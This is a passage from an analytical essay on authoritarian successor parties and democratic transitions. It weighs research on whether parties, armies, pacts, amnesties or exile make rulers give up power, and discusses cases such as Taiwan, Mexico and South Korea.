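Miller then estimates what the old party's success does to democracy. Simply comparing democracies where the party won again with those where it did not would be misleading, because a failing democracy may drive voters back to the old party. Before Mexico's 2012 election, for instance, 43 percent of the public believed that conditions had been better under the PRI dictatorship. The economy had been mediocre since the transition, and a drug war had killed tens of thousands. Loxton cites research showing that successor parties in post-communist countries did better in regions where the economy had done worse.

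Miller therefore uses an instrumental variable, a factor that makes the old party more likely to succeed but has no other effect on democracy. If democracies do worse where this factor favours the old party, the party's success is probably the reason. He finds that the old party's success makes democracy less likely to survive and lowers its quality.

This method depends on the factor affecting democracy only through the party. Most things that help an old ruling party probably affect democracy in other ways too. A strong state or a record of growth probably helps democracy, so either would make Miller's method understate the harm. Electoral rules that shut out new parties are a bigger problem, because they could damage democracy whether or not the old party wins.

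Miller compares democracies with other democracies, but without a successor party some of these countries might still be dictatorships. In *Research Interests*, a summary of his work, he traces some transitions to ruling parties that were confident about elections. If a party brings about a transition that would not otherwise have happened, citizens may be better off even with a damaged democracy, but the damage brings no such benefit if the rulers would have left anyway.

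### Three former dictators who came back

A successor party does most harm when it wins an election and then ends democracy. Loxton describes three cases.

Joaquín Balaguer ruled the Dominican Republic from 1966 to 1978 through the Social Christian Reformist Party. He then lost a relatively free and fair election, which made his country the first in Latin America to democratise in the third wave of democratisation. Voters returned him to office in 1986, and he installed a competitive authoritarian regime, in which the opposition can run for office but the government tilts elections in its favour. After a disputed election in 1994, he agreed to leave office within two years.

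Didier Ratsiraka lost Madagascar's first democratic election in 1993, after his party, AREMA, had been the official party for nearly two decades. He won the presidency back and took office in 1997, then packed the election commission and the constitutional court, harassed his opponents and resorted to fraud. He fled the country in 2002 after another disputed election.

Daniel Ortega's Sandinistas ruled Nicaragua from 1979 to 1990. He returned to the presidency in 2007, and his government took over the electoral council, harassed opponents and committed fraud. Police arrested several of his likely challengers before the 2021 election, and his wife became co-president in 2025.

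Loxton points out that all three men were former dictators as well as candidates of successor parties. He suggests that the party may not be to blame, because former dictators may tend to act dictatorially anyway. His list of six former dictators who returned with successor parties allows a rough check. The other three, Banzer in Bolivia, Pedro Pires in Cape Verde and Dési Bouterse in Suriname, did not end democracy. Four more former dictators, Mathieu Kérékou in Benin, Manuel Pinto da Costa in São Tomé and Príncipe, and Olusegun Obasanjo and Muhammadu Buhari in Nigeria, won presidential elections without a successor party, and none of them restored dictatorship.

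Three of the six former dictators with a successor party ended democracy, and none of the four without one did. A party may have made this easier, for instance by supplying loyal people to put on courts and election commissions. But with only ten cases, all three breakdowns would fall among the six with parties about one time in six even if parties made no difference.

If the danger comes mainly from the former dictator rather than his party, a country could bar him from the presidency and let the party compete. Guatemala's constitution kept Ríos Montt off the presidential ballot in the 1990s, and his party won the 1999 election with another candidate. But such a bar gives a dictator more to lose by leaving power, and he is often the person whose consent to a transition matters most.

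Loxton's coding rules may also leave out some relevant cases. Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, was information minister under Slobodan Milošević, and many observers blame him for eroding democracy. But the party he helped to found does not count as a successor party because it dates from 2008, eight years after Milošević fell.

### The PRI in the Mexican states

A successor party can also keep dictatorship going in part of a country. When the PRI lost Mexico's presidency in 2000, it still controlled many state and municipal governments, and in some states it kept using fraud, intimidation and public resources against its opponents. In Slater's view, this local power helped the party accept defeat, but it also meant that the transition had barely reached people in those states.

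Local strongholds also helped the PRI return to national power, according to Loxton. Enrique Peña Nieto, who won the presidency for the party in 2012, had been governor of the State of Mexico, which the PRI had run without a break for more than eighty years. But the party also had real support. At the time of the transition, 38 percent of Mexicans identified with it, more than with the two main opposition parties combined, so it is hard to say how many of its later victories depended on dirty tactics.

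The PRI did not end democracy after it regained the presidency in 2012. It lost the 2018 presidential election badly and handed over power, and in 2023 it lost the State of Mexico too. Critics now worry more about Morena, which beat the PRI in 2018 and has since replaced the country's judges with elected ones. In Mexico, the successor party kept some states undemocratic for years, but voters were eventually able to remove it.

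### Whether successor parties stabilise party systems

Several scholars argue that successor parties help new democracies by stabilising the party system. Democracy tends to work better when the same parties compete from one election to the next and have roots in society. Otherwise a governing party may disappear before voters can punish it.

Grzymala-Busse found that in Poland and Hungary, where ex-communist parties lost power and then recovered, competition settled into a contest between parties from the old regime and parties from the opposition to it, which gave voters a clear choice. The former communists' long experience of government also made them effective critics when out of office.

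Riedl makes a similar argument about Africa. In Ghana, Rawlings had brought local notables into his ruling coalition, and they later mobilised votes for the NDC. Benin's ruling party had made enemies of such notables by trying to replace them, and it collapsed. Where the old party stayed strong, she finds, its rivals had an organisation to copy and a common opponent, and politicians were less likely to switch sides. Strong outgoing rulers also tended to leave electoral rules that made new parties hard to start. Riedl counts these rules as a source of stability, but Miller finds that they help old ruling parties win. So a stable party system may partly reflect the unfairness that critics object to.

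The stability did not always last. Grzymala-Busse has since found that former authoritarians who reinvent themselves as democrats fare worst in the long run, according to the Stanford News article *Stanford study examines political reckoning of authoritarians in the face of crises*. In Loxton's summary of her later work, voters severely punished the Polish and Hungarian parties for failing to provide the competent government they had promised. Hungary's Socialists fell from 43 percent of the vote in 2006 to 19 percent in 2010, when Viktor Orbán's Fidesz won a two-thirds majority that allowed it to rewrite the constitution. The Czech communists, who had never really broken with the past, survived much longer as a protest party.

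In 2016 Loxton cited El Salvador's party system as one of the most stable in Latin America, with ARENA, the authoritarian successor party, as the main party on the right. Three years later Nayib Bukele won the presidency by running against both established parties, and in 2021 his allies in the legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber. ARENA had long stabilised elections, but it offered little protection once voters had turned against the parties of the transition.

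Self and Hicken (2020), in *Authoritarian Legacies and Democratic Party Building*, test the effect on parties across many countries. Their index, based on expert surveys, runs from 0 to 1 and covers whether parties have permanent national organisations, local branches, distinct platforms and legislators who vote together, and whether they appeal to voters with programmes or handouts. They compare the average level in each new democracy with the level in the years before the transition. Their main samples contain 89 and 70 cases, depending on the dataset.

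Countries with strong parties under dictatorship tend to have strong parties afterwards. With other factors held constant, a country that scored 0.2 higher on party strength before the transition scored about 0.05 to 0.07 higher in the first year of democracy. The link weakens over the following decade.

Successor parties as a group have no independent effect in these results, but the two subtypes differ. Countries with a reactive successor party, such as the UDI, have better organised parties overall than countries with no successor party. When Self and Hicken look only at countries with a successor party, those with a former ruling party have less well organised parties than those with a reactive one, and the gap grows with the strength of parties under the dictatorship. They argue that a reactive party brings experience and a recognisable brand into democracy but has to compete on roughly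 equal terms, while a strong former ruling party can hold its rivals back. They contrast Golkar, which was too weak to dominate Indonesia and whose rivals copied its structure, with Paraguay's Colorado Party, which democratised from a position of strength and then set rules in its own favour.

The evidence that former ruling parties do harm is weaker than the evidence that reactive parties help. When Self and Hicken compare countries with a former ruling party to all other countries, including those without any successor party, they find no effect. The index also averages over all the parties in a country, so it does not directly measure whether one party stunts the others. *How Surviving Authoritarian Parties Shape Party Development and Election Quality*, a summary of the version Self and Hicken published in 2025, reports additional evidence that surviving ruling parties can use their power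 to undermine clean elections. This supports the explanation, although a country can have well-organised parties without being a good democracy.

Another result bears directly on Slater and Wong's theory. When the old elite started the transition and already had a strong party, parties were less well organised afterwards than their earlier strength would suggest. Self and Hicken suspect that incumbents who leave without popular pressure shape competition for their own benefit. However, their category of transitions from above also includes coups and foreign invasions, in which the rulers did not choose to concede.

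If the difference between the subtypes is real, it creates a trade-off. A former ruling party with a large organisation gives rulers the best reason to expect victory, but it is also the most likely to hold its rivals back. A reactive party seems better for democracy, but its founders often create it in a hurry, so it gives them less assurance when they decide whether to leave power.

### Populists as the greater danger

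Loxton now thinks that successor parties are not the main threat to democracy. In the 2026 interview with Gultasli, he said that they push a country back to authoritarian rule only in rare cases, and that populism is the more significant common thread in recent backsliding, citing Hungary, Turkey, Brazil and the United States. Populist leaders promise to smash the elites and return power to the people, but once elected they concentrate power in their own hands and tilt the political playing field.

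This is an expert's reading of prominent cases rather than a statistical comparison, and it does not contradict Miller. Populists could be behind most of the backsliding in the world today even if a successor party's return to power makes democracy worse where it happens. For someone designing a transition, the effect of a successor party's return matters more than who causes most backsliding worldwide.

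The two categories also overlap. Some successor parties campaign as populists, as Loxton acknowledges, and some populists celebrate a dictatorship they had little part in running. Jair Bolsonaro was only an army captain under Brazil's military regime, but he made his admiration for it part of his appeal. Loxton and the political scientist Timothy Power have studied how politicians from that regime's official party scattered across Brazil's other parties after 1985. Figures connected with military rule dominated the party system for about twenty years, and their influence extended far beyond the official successor party. Counting only that party therefore understates how much of the old order survived. But because these politicians also succeeded in other parties, much of the old order would probably have survived without a successor party.

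## The case that other guarantees matter more than a party

When Brazil's generals handed the presidency to a civilian in 1985, the army kept its weapons, its budget and its chain of command. None of this depended on how many votes the regime's old party won. Some scholars think that protections like these, along with deals between elites, amnesties and refuge abroad, do more than a party to persuade rulers to step down. On this view, a successor party is often a by-product of leaving, because people who have lost power, or know they are about to, turn to elections when they have no other way back to power.

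### Officers who can return to the barracks

Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, compared 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule. In a single-party regime, a party controls access to office. In a personalist regime, access depends on one man, who may be a military officer or lead his own party.

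Geddes reports a consensus among researchers that most professional soldiers value the survival and effectiveness of the armed forces above anything else, including office. The worst outcome for them is one part of the army fighting another. She illustrates this with a game between a majority of officers who would rather stay in the barracks and a minority who would rather govern. The majority gets 5 if the whole army is in the barracks and 4 if the whole army governs, and the minority's payoffs are the reverse. If the minority tries to seize power alone and fails, it gets −20, because plotters face court martial or execution. Both factions therefore want above all to act together, and even the officers who prefer to govern lose only one point when the whole army returns to the barracks.

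In her version for a ruling party, the leader's faction gets an illustrative payoff of 10 and its rivals get 8 while both hold office, and both get 0 if the party loses power. She expects officers to give up power more easily than a ruling party because they have another career waiting, and a nervous civilian government often raises their pay and budgets. Her data on regimes since 1946 fit this.

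| Type of regime | Average length | Average share that fell in any five-year period | Change in income per person in the year before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 9 years | 35% | +0.4% |
| Personalist | 15 years | 20% | −0.5% |
| Single-party | 23 years | 8% | about −4% |

Military rulers usually negotiated their exit, often before the economy was in serious trouble. Single-party regimes held on through much worse.

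However, Geddes's coding rules exclude the cases Slater and Wong rely on most. She treats a single-party regime as over only once the party has lost control of the executive. Taiwan and Mexico had held elections that observers judged free and fair, but she still counted them as dictatorships in 1998 because the ruling party had kept the presidency. If Taiwan, Mexico and four similar countries count as transitions, the share of single-party regimes that still existed in 1998 falls from 50 to 33 percent.

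Geddes excludes a military regime's highest officials from those who can return to the barracks, and they are also the most likely to face trial. Members of a personal ruler's circle are worse off, since they live off the state, share in its corruption and have no institution to return to. The ruler usually has no strong organisation behind him, because he has removed the able followers who might have replaced him. Of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's data, only four survived for long after the dictator died or lost office. The rulers with the most to fear from leaving office are therefore badly placed to build a party that would make their exit safer.

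### Pacts and amnesties

A pact is an agreement among rival elites to share or alternate power, divide the spoils of office and exclude certain policies from debate, usually shutting out other groups. Political scientists drew the idea from Venezuela, Colombia and Spain. Geddes finds such pacts extremely uncommon elsewhere and says most attempts fail. Scholars mainly study the pacts that lasted, which makes pacts look more reliable than they are. Honduran politicians copied Colombia's pact in 1971, and a coup ended theirs a year later.

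A pact doesn't fully remove the need for parties. Geddes thinks a successful one requires well-organised parties that can control their factions and keep their promises, and countries with little experience of democracy rarely have such parties.

An amnesty is easier to arrange, since outgoing rulers can decree one themselves, as Pinochet's government did in 1978. But rulers lose most of their bargaining power when they leave office. Argentina's junta gave its members an amnesty in September 1983, shortly before the elections, and the new Congress annulled it in December. A court convicted several junta members in 1985. In 1987, after a mutiny by army officers, Congress exempted most lower-ranking officers from prosecution. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 2005, when the army was much weaker, and trials resumed.

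Geddes, drawing on Wendy Hunter's research on Brazil, says an army's protection depends on whether it can credibly threaten violence when it needs to, with or without a signed amnesty. Argentina's history fits this well. Former ruling parties have even less power than armies to enforce a deal. Geddes says their only real resource is popular support, so their leaders have good reason to want a party that can win votes.

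When she wrote, broken promises did not seem a serious danger. No democratic government had prosecuted more than a few people for the crimes of an earlier dictatorship, with or without an amnesty, and most had prosecuted no one. International norms have since become stricter. According to Gonzalez-Ocantos (2024), in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Repression under Authoritarianism*, new democracies now face pressure from these norms to at least debate what to do about past abuses, with Argentina's trials and South Africa's truth commission as the models. A ruler who leaves today therefore has less reason to trust a promise of forgiveness.

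Even so, some amnesties last long enough to be useful. El Salvador's truth commission named forty military officers in 1993, and the backlash included rumours of a coup and the rapid passage of an amnesty law. ARENA, the country's successor party, held the presidency at the time. The law protected the officers for 23 years, until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2016.

### Secret files in eastern Europe

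In 1989 the communist rulers of several countries offered free elections in return for promises of amnesty. They could not enforce these promises, but many of the opposition parties that won the elections kept the promises anyway. *Captured Commitments* (Nalepa 2010) explains both the rulers' offer and the winners' decision to honor the amnesty with a model in which the opposition has "skeletons in its closet".

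The secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition, and the outgoing rulers knew who they were, while the opposition's leaders could only guess. A new government that opened the files to punish communists might therefore expose some of its own members as informers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opposition party would gain 10 from exposing the old regime's agents but would lose 40 if the files also named its own leaders. It does better to keep its promise not to expose them if it thinks the chance that its leaders are named is above 25 percent. The communists know what the files contain, and they can give up power more safely when the opposition has many informers in it. Their willingness to hold elections may therefore make the opposition more suspicious of its own members.

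Other scholars had argued that fear of punishment mattered less in eastern Europe than in Latin America, because communist parties lacked the coercive power of outgoing juntas. In *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010), Nalepa argues that this fear clearly affected both sides, especially during the round-table talks that set the terms of the transitions.

A parliamentary majority did not give complete protection. One puzzle in the book discussed in New Books Network's *Monika Nalepa on Transitional Justice in Post-Communist Europe* is why some countries adopted transitional justice while the communists' successors held a majority. Poland, for example, passed a law in 1997 to screen officials for past work with the secret police while a coalition led by former communists governed.

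Nalepa has since emphasised the harm the silence does. In Gonzalez-Ocantos's summary of her later book, *After Authoritarianism*, former informers in high office can be blackmailed by anyone who can prove what they did, so voters may elect representatives who can't freely represent them. Gonzalez-Ocantos finds the argument original but asks why a blackmailer would demand policy changes rather than money or other favours.

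Few rulers could rely on this guarantee. Communist states had tens of thousands of informers whose names only the secret police knew. Nalepa contrasts these states with Spain's dictatorship, which did not depend on such a network.

### Reserved powers and exile

An outgoing regime can keep some power for itself instead of trusting a promise. Myanmar's 2008 constitution gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block amendments, along with control of three security ministries. The generals could therefore let the opposition form a government in 2016 after their own party had lost badly. But these privileges did not stop the army from seizing power again in 2021.

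Reserved powers can also lapse. Geddes points out that elected politicians have strong incentives to change any institution that disadvantages a large group of citizens. In her view, dictatorships have locked in their policies only where many citizens benefited. Even Pinochet's arrangements, she wrote, depended on about a third of voters continuing to favour conservative parties. Chile abolished its appointed senators in 2005. If Geddes is right, a successor party helps keep the other guarantees in place, so it is hard to weigh the party against them.

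Exile protects a ruler and perhaps some of his money, but he gives up office and most of his influence. His safety also depends on the government that takes him in. Charles Taylor resigned as Liberia's president in 2003 and went to Nigeria, which took him in even though a UN-backed court had indicted him. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and the court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that international prosecution has changed which rulers go into exile. Since British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998, rulers responsible for atrocities have been much less likely to go abroad than other rulers, a difference he did not find before then. The threat of trial may discourage atrocities, but it also gives the worst rulers a reason to stay in power. If exile is no longer safe, a loyal army or a party in parliament becomes more valuable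 to them.

### Parties that do not outlast their founders

A party makes poor insurance if it collapses soon after the ruler leaves. Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied dictatorships around the world from 1946 to 2008 and found that most ruling parties did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader, including many that other researchers had coded as running single-party regimes. In Guinea, President Sékou Touré had a party, a legislature and regular elections, but the army took over within days of his death in 1984 and dissolved the party.

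Meng's result is a useful warning against assuming that every dictator with a party has a strong one. But it also reflects how leaders fall, because a coup that removes a leader often destroys his party too. It is little evidence of how such parties would do in free elections. Most ruling parties are also not the personal creations of men like Touré. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers all ruling parties from 1940 to 2015, shows that sitting dictators did not create most of them.

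A personal party can be excellent insurance for its founder but offer much less to younger colleagues who hope for careers in it, as happened with Hugo Banzer's party in Bolivia. Banzer founded it in 1979, the year after a coup overthrew him, and returned to the presidency through it in 1997. In an election a few weeks after his death in 2002, the party won about 3 percent of the vote.

Banzer also can't have left power because of a party that did not yet exist. The same is true of Tunisia's Ben Ali and of Guatemala's Ríos Montt, whom fellow officers removed in 1983 and who founded his party at the end of the decade. Loxton's count of successor parties includes some founded after the transition, so it does not measure how often a party could have influenced the decision to leave.

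### Former officials who scatter

Many people from the old regime don't need a successor party, because another party will take them. Loxton and Power (2021), in *Introducing Authoritarian Diasporas*, define an authoritarian diaspora as the dispersion of former authoritarian officials across several parties or other electoral vehicles before or after a transition to competitive elections. Some officials start new parties, some join existing ones, and others run as independents.

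Brazil is the main example. In the first free legislative elections, in 1986, 219 people who had held office under the military regime won seats, about 40 percent of the new Congress. Only about 15 percent of them still belonged to the regime's official party. About 45 percent had joined the Liberal Front Party, founded by defectors from the official party, and about a third were in the party that had been the legal opposition under military rule. By 1989, former members of the official party represented twelve parties in Congress.

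Officials of a fallen regime can do better by dispersing among other parties than by staying together in the old one. Michael Buehler and Ronnie Nataatmadja, whose research Loxton and Power summarise, compared the Philippines with Indonesia. Ferdinand Marcos's party largely collapsed after he fell, while Golkar outlasted Suharto's rule and kept most of his officials. Yet former officials survived politically at a higher rate in the Philippines. In Kenya, the old ruling party, KANU, largely collapsed after losing the presidency in 2002, but virtually every major party had roots in it. Adrienne LeBas and Kyle Gray found that KANU's veterans did better in elections than other politicians.

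Loxton and Power adapt Dahl's axiom to explain who leaves. Politicians are more likely to disperse the more that staying loyal to the old party would hurt them compared with defecting. Defecting does less harm to people whose political capital is their own, such as a family name, a fortune or a network of local clients. The Philippine politicians had mostly brought such networks with them when they joined Marcos. The head of a secret police force has little such capital to offer another party, so a diaspora probably protects local bosses better than the people most exposed to prosecution.

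Loxton and Power themselves doubt that the prospect of scattering encourages rulers to leave, because it is messy and uncertain. They think officials in a dictatorship are more likely to start a transition if they expect to stay united in a strong successor party. They also suspect that diasporas do more harm to democracy than successor parties do, partly because voters can no longer tell from a party's name who served the old regime. They acknowledge that these are mostly hypotheses. If they are right, diasporas help to explain how old elites survive a transition, but not why rulers agree to one.

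### Parties that rulers expect to found

Those who think parties matter can reply that rulers act on expectations. A party need not exist when a ruler decides to leave power, as long as he has reason to think he could build one. Rawlings had his defence committees for years before he founded the NDC, and he could see how useful they would be in an election.

Spain is probably the best example. Adolfo Suárez, who had led the official movement of Franco's regime, became prime minister in 1976 and in November persuaded the Francoist parliament to accept free elections. He had no party of his own. A few weeks before the vote in June 1977, he became the leader of a new centrist coalition, which won. He had reason to expect allies, since he controlled the government and, as Loxton and Power note, the regime already contained factions that new parties could draw on.

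Research on existing parties gives some support to the idea that organisation makes conceding easier. Kavasoglu (2022), in *Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule*, finds that strong ruling parties generally stabilise dictatorships but make substantial democratic reforms from above more likely when a regime is changing. He argues that a strong party leaves the ruler and his allies with less to lose from democracy and helps them act together. A ruler who only hopes to found a party does not yet have these advantages, so he may be less able to count on keeping influence.

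The reply does not work for cases like Banzer's, in which the ruler did not choose to leave. It is also hard to disprove, because one can claim that almost any ruler who left voluntarily privately hoped for a party. It is more convincing when there is evidence from before the decision to leave, such as money set aside for campaigns, local networks prepared for elections or an electoral law drafted to suit a party that did not yet exist.

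A party can also encourage a transition without being good insurance in the long run. The party that Suárez led to victory in 1977 fell to less than 7 percent of the vote in 1982. By then Spain had a democratic constitution, and the Socialists took office peacefully.

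## Whether rulers with strong parties give up power sooner

If a party makes it safer to leave office, dictatorships with strong parties should turn into democracies more readily than those without. Party strength should make little difference if outgoing rulers are protected mainly by armies, pacts and amnesties. A single transition such as Spain's can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what Suárez would have done without the hope of a party. Several political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of dictatorships.

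### The cross-country tests

Wright and Escribà-Folch's *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* covers dictatorships in 108 countries between 1946 and 2002. They estimate separately the chance that a dictatorship gives way to democracy and the chance that it gives way to another dictatorship. Dictatorships with a legislature were less likely to give way to a new dictatorship, while dictatorships with parties were more likely to become democracies. They argue that this is because a party, unlike the dictatorship's legislature, can keep protecting the old elite after the transition.

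Strong parties may not be what leads rulers to give up power sooner. A ruler who already expects to have to hold elections may set up a party to prepare for them, and a country that is growing richer may produce both strong parties and democracy. Wright and Escribà-Folch's models allow for influence in both directions, but how well they do this depends on assumptions about why rulers set up parties, which can't be checked directly. Many single-party regimes also fell within a few years of 1989, when the Soviet Union stopped supporting its allies, so that change alone may explain many of the cases.

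Their measure is also crude. Kavasoglu points out that they, like most researchers, inferred a party's strength from its type of regime, assuming that ruling parties are strong under party rule and weak under generals and personal dictators. He checked this against V-Party, a dataset from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project in which country experts rated parties on five-point scales. The assumption holds on average. On an index centred near zero, the median ruling party scores 0.90 in party-based regimes, 0.06 in personalist regimes and −0.08 in military ones. But the ranges overlap widely, and some personal dictators had parties as strong as the typical party in a party-based regime.

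*Autocratic Ruling Parties During Regime Transitions* (Kavasoglu, 2020) uses these ratings to study 161 ruling parties between 1970 and 2015. Its index adds up five items: how far the party is more than a vehicle for one leader, how united its leaders are, how widely it has permanent local offices, how active its people are in local communities, and how close its ties are to unions, churches and similar organizations.

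The last three items measure the party's reach, which wins votes. The first two matter because, as Kavasoglu argues, members of a regime want different things when it starts to change. Some see democracy as their best hope and others want to fight on. If the party has committees that make real decisions, the reformers can use them to strike a deal with the hardliners, and each side can check that the other keeps it. If the party is divided, its leaders may defect partway through the transition. President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia allowed multiparty elections in 1991 because he thought he would win. Several senior members of his party joined the opposition, and he lost heavily.

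Kavasoglu counts 96 regime changes, cases where the ruling party lost power to a new dictatorship or the country democratised. In 25 of them, the incumbents began and carried out the main democratic reforms. The other 71 include coups, civil wars, foreign interventions and transitions that protesters forced.

He then estimates together the chance that a regime changes in a given year and the chance that a change, if it comes, is a democratisation led by the incumbents. He does this because the regimes that change are not a random sample. A ruler's private plans, which no dataset records, could affect both whether the regime changes and how. He finds that regimes with stronger parties were less likely to change, but that when they did, the incumbents were more likely to lead a transition to democracy.

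Something else may produce both strong parties and orderly transitions, so Kavasoglu controls for how each party began, for example in a revolution or as the creation of a sitting dictator. He also uses the average strength of ruling parties in a country's region as an instrumental variable. This average predicts the strength of a country's own party because countries tend to copy their neighbours' institutions, but it can't reflect anything peculiar to that country, such as a ruler who builds up his party because he already intends to hold elections.

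The instrument is valid only if parties in neighbouring countries are connected with how a dictatorship ends solely through the strength of its own party. Kavasoglu thinks a direct connection is unlikely, but there is some reason to doubt this. Communist parties are by far the strongest in his data, with a median score of 1.58, and many of them ruled neighbouring countries in eastern Europe that lost Soviet backing at the same time. That shock could have led incumbents across the region to negotiate their exit, however strong their parties were.

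The sample is also small, at 25 cases, and the coding may account for part of the result. Kavasoglu does not count a transition as led by the incumbents if the country democratised because the ruling party unexpectedly lost an election. Rulers with strong parties lose less often, so when they open up the system they are more likely to be among the 25. Some rulers with weak parties may have been just as willing to hold an election, but wrongly expected to win.

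### Why strong parties also prolong dictatorship

It is at least as well established that strong parties help dictatorships last. Geddes's early comparison found that single-party regimes lasted more than twice as long as military ones, and later researchers have found similar results with better data. Reuter (2021), in *Why Do Ruling Parties Extend Authoritarian Rule?*, tried to find out which features of a party are responsible. He used V-Party ratings for 1972 to 2019 to estimate the chance that a regime would break down in a given year, whatever replaced it. He controlled for the country's income and urbanisation, the party's age, how democratic the regime already was, and whether it was communist.

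Local organisation had the clearest effect. Regimes whose party activists were very active in local communities (the 95th percentile) had a 2.8 percent chance of breaking down each year, compared with 9.5 percent where activists were barely active (the 5th percentile). At those rates, half of the regimes with very active parties would be gone after about 24 years, and half of those with barely active parties after about seven.

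Reuter finds weaker support for the explanation most scholars prefer, that an institutionalised party keeps the elite loyal by making careers predictable. Regimes whose leader picked parliamentary candidates alone had a yearly risk of about 6.5 percent, against 3.5 percent where more people had a say, but this result did not hold in every check. At least among regimes with a ruling party, it made no difference how far the party served one man's will. Reuter warns that the weaker support may reflect a measurement problem, since outsiders can see branch offices more easily than the inner workings of a dictatorship.

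Hindsight may also have influenced the experts. Someone who rates a party decades later knows how long its regime lasted, and may be inclined to remember the party as strong if that was a long time. This would affect Kavasoglu's study too, but his main finding is harder to explain by hindsight because it concerns how a regime ended rather than how long it lasted.

Both findings can be true, because they apply to different situations. In an ordinary year, a strong party mobilises supporters, gathers information and makes protest or a coup less likely, so the ruler is less likely to face a crisis in which he has to choose whether to give up power. If a crisis comes, the party gives him a reasonable hope of winning an election and a way to win his colleagues' agreement.

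Whether rulers with strong parties concede sooner then depends on the sizes of the two effects. Suppose that incumbents with weak parties lead democratisation in 20 percent of breakdowns, compared with an average of 26 percent for all parties in Kavasoglu's data. With Reuter's yearly breakdown risk of 9.5 percent, 1.9 percent of these regimes would concede each year. If the yearly risk with strong parties is 2.8 percent, their incumbents would have to lead democratisation in 68 percent of breakdowns to match that. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies measure party strength differently and cover different sets of regimes. Still, a strong party's effect on how dictatorships end would have to be very large to make up for the years it adds.

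A strong party therefore probably doesn't bring democracy sooner on average. Skigin and Pérez-Liñán's model, in which popularity helps a ruler as much under dictatorship as in a free election, supports this conclusion. But a strong party may make a dictatorship more likely to end through peaceful negotiation instead of a coup or civil war.

Wright and Escribà-Folch find that parties make democratisation more likely. This seems harder to reconcile with Kavasoglu and Reuter's result, but Wright and Escribà-Folch compare regimes with and without parties, while Kavasoglu and Reuter compare regimes whose parties differ in strength. Having a party may bring elections and politicians who know how to contest them, even if strengthening that party mostly helps the dictator.

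### Taiwan, 1986 to 1996

The Kuomintang (KMT) retreated to Taiwan in 1949, after losing the Chinese civil war, and governed the island under martial law. Chin and Rector (2025) describe this as a personalist single-party regime, first under Chiang Kai-shek and then under his son Chiang Ching-kuo, who died in 1988.

The KMT banned new parties but held local elections, in which independents could stand. According to *Slow and Steady*, a study of Taiwan from 1946 to 1977, the party set up these elections to legitimise its rule at home and abroad, largely controlled the conditions for winning them, and expanded them over time. By the mid-1980s it had decades of practice at winning votes and a fairly good idea of how many it could win.

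In March 1986 Chiang called for political reform, and he soon appointed a group of senior party figures to draw up proposals. Before they finished, opposition politicians broke the ban and founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) on 28 September. Chiang did not arrest the founders. In October he told Katharine Graham, the chairman of The Washington Post Company, that he would lift martial law, and he did so the following July.

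There is little direct evidence of what Chiang expected. His diaries stop in 1979, so his reasoning in 1986 is known mostly from aides, who recalled him saying that power is easy to use and that it is hard to know when not to use it. But he had little reason to fear losing office. The KMT won about two thirds of the vote in the December 1986 elections, and the DPP won less than a quarter. Those elections filled only a minority of the seats in the legislature. Most members had been elected on the Chinese mainland in the 1940s and had never faced re-election, so the KMT could not have lost its majority however people voted. Chiang also insisted that new parties accept the constitution and reject both communism and independence for Taiwan.

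The riskier steps came under his successor, Lee Teng-hui. In 1990 Taiwan's constitutional court ordered the members from the mainland to retire by the end of 1991. The KMT won about 71 percent of the vote in the National Assembly election that December, and 53 percent a year later in the first election for the whole legislature. In 1994 the KMT amended the constitution to let voters elect the president directly. Lee won the first such election in March 1996 with 54 percent, shortly after China had fired missiles into the waters off the island. In a report on Taiwan, V-Dem dates the first democratic elections to 1996 and stresses how gradual the change was.

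This sequence fits Slater and Wong's theory well. The party saw good results from almost every step before taking the next, and could have slowed down if the results had been worse.

Taiwan fits Kavasoglu's mechanism less well. In 1986, Chiang's personal authority, rather than any committee, seems to have kept the hardliners quiet. In the 1990s the party was openly split. Lee was the first native Taiwanese to lead the party, whose elders had come from the mainland, and many of them wanted an assembly to keep choosing the president. A direct election made him less dependent on them, so he had a personal motive for democracy that the party as a whole lacked. Some of his opponents left in 1993 and founded the New Party.

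Foreign pressure helps explain the timing. The United States withdrew diplomatic recognition from Taiwan in 1979 but still sold it arms. In 1984 gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence murdered Henry Liu, a Chinese-American journalist, in California, which caused outrage in Congress. Ferdinand Marcos, another American ally, fell from power in February 1986, a month before Chiang called for reform.

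Protest mattered more later on. In March 1990 thousands of students occupied a square in Taipei to demand direct elections and the retirement of the mainland members. Lee received their representatives and called a national conference on reform. None of the protests came close to bringing down the regime, and the government had shown that it could respond with repression when it jailed much of the opposition's leadership after a rally in Kaohsiung in December 1979. The KMT was at least as strong in 1979 as in 1986, so its strength alone can't explain why Chiang changed course. By 1986 he was under more pressure, older and in worse health. The party's strength better explains why he and Lee could go so far without much fear.

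They were largely right about the party's prospects. The KMT lost the presidency in 2000, when its vote split between two candidates. *Taiwan 2016 elections are not about China* describes a three-way race that Chen Shui-bian of the DPP won with only a minority of the vote. The KMT won the presidency back in 2008.

### South Korea in June 1987

South Korea's rulers had much less reason to be confident. General Chun Doo-hwan took control through a coup in December 1979 and a second takeover in May 1980, and founded the Democratic Justice Party in 1981. In Kavasoglu's data, parties that sitting dictators create tend to be weaker than others. Chun's party won only about 35 percent of the vote in the 1985 legislative election, and it kept its majority because a rule gave the largest party extra seats. The government could control the electoral college that chose the president.

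Chun had promised to leave office in February 1988. In April 1987 he broke off talks about direct elections and announced that the electoral college would choose his successor. People were already angry that police had tortured a student to death in January. On 10 June the party nominated Roh Tae-woo, a fellow general who had helped Chun seize power, and protests spread to cities across the country, with office workers joining the students. On 19 June Chun prepared to send in the army, then held back. That day the American ambassador had brought him a letter from President Ronald Reagan and warned him against using troops. On 29 June Roh announced that the party would accept direct presidential elections and restore the political rights of Kim Dae-jung, one of the two main opposition leaders.

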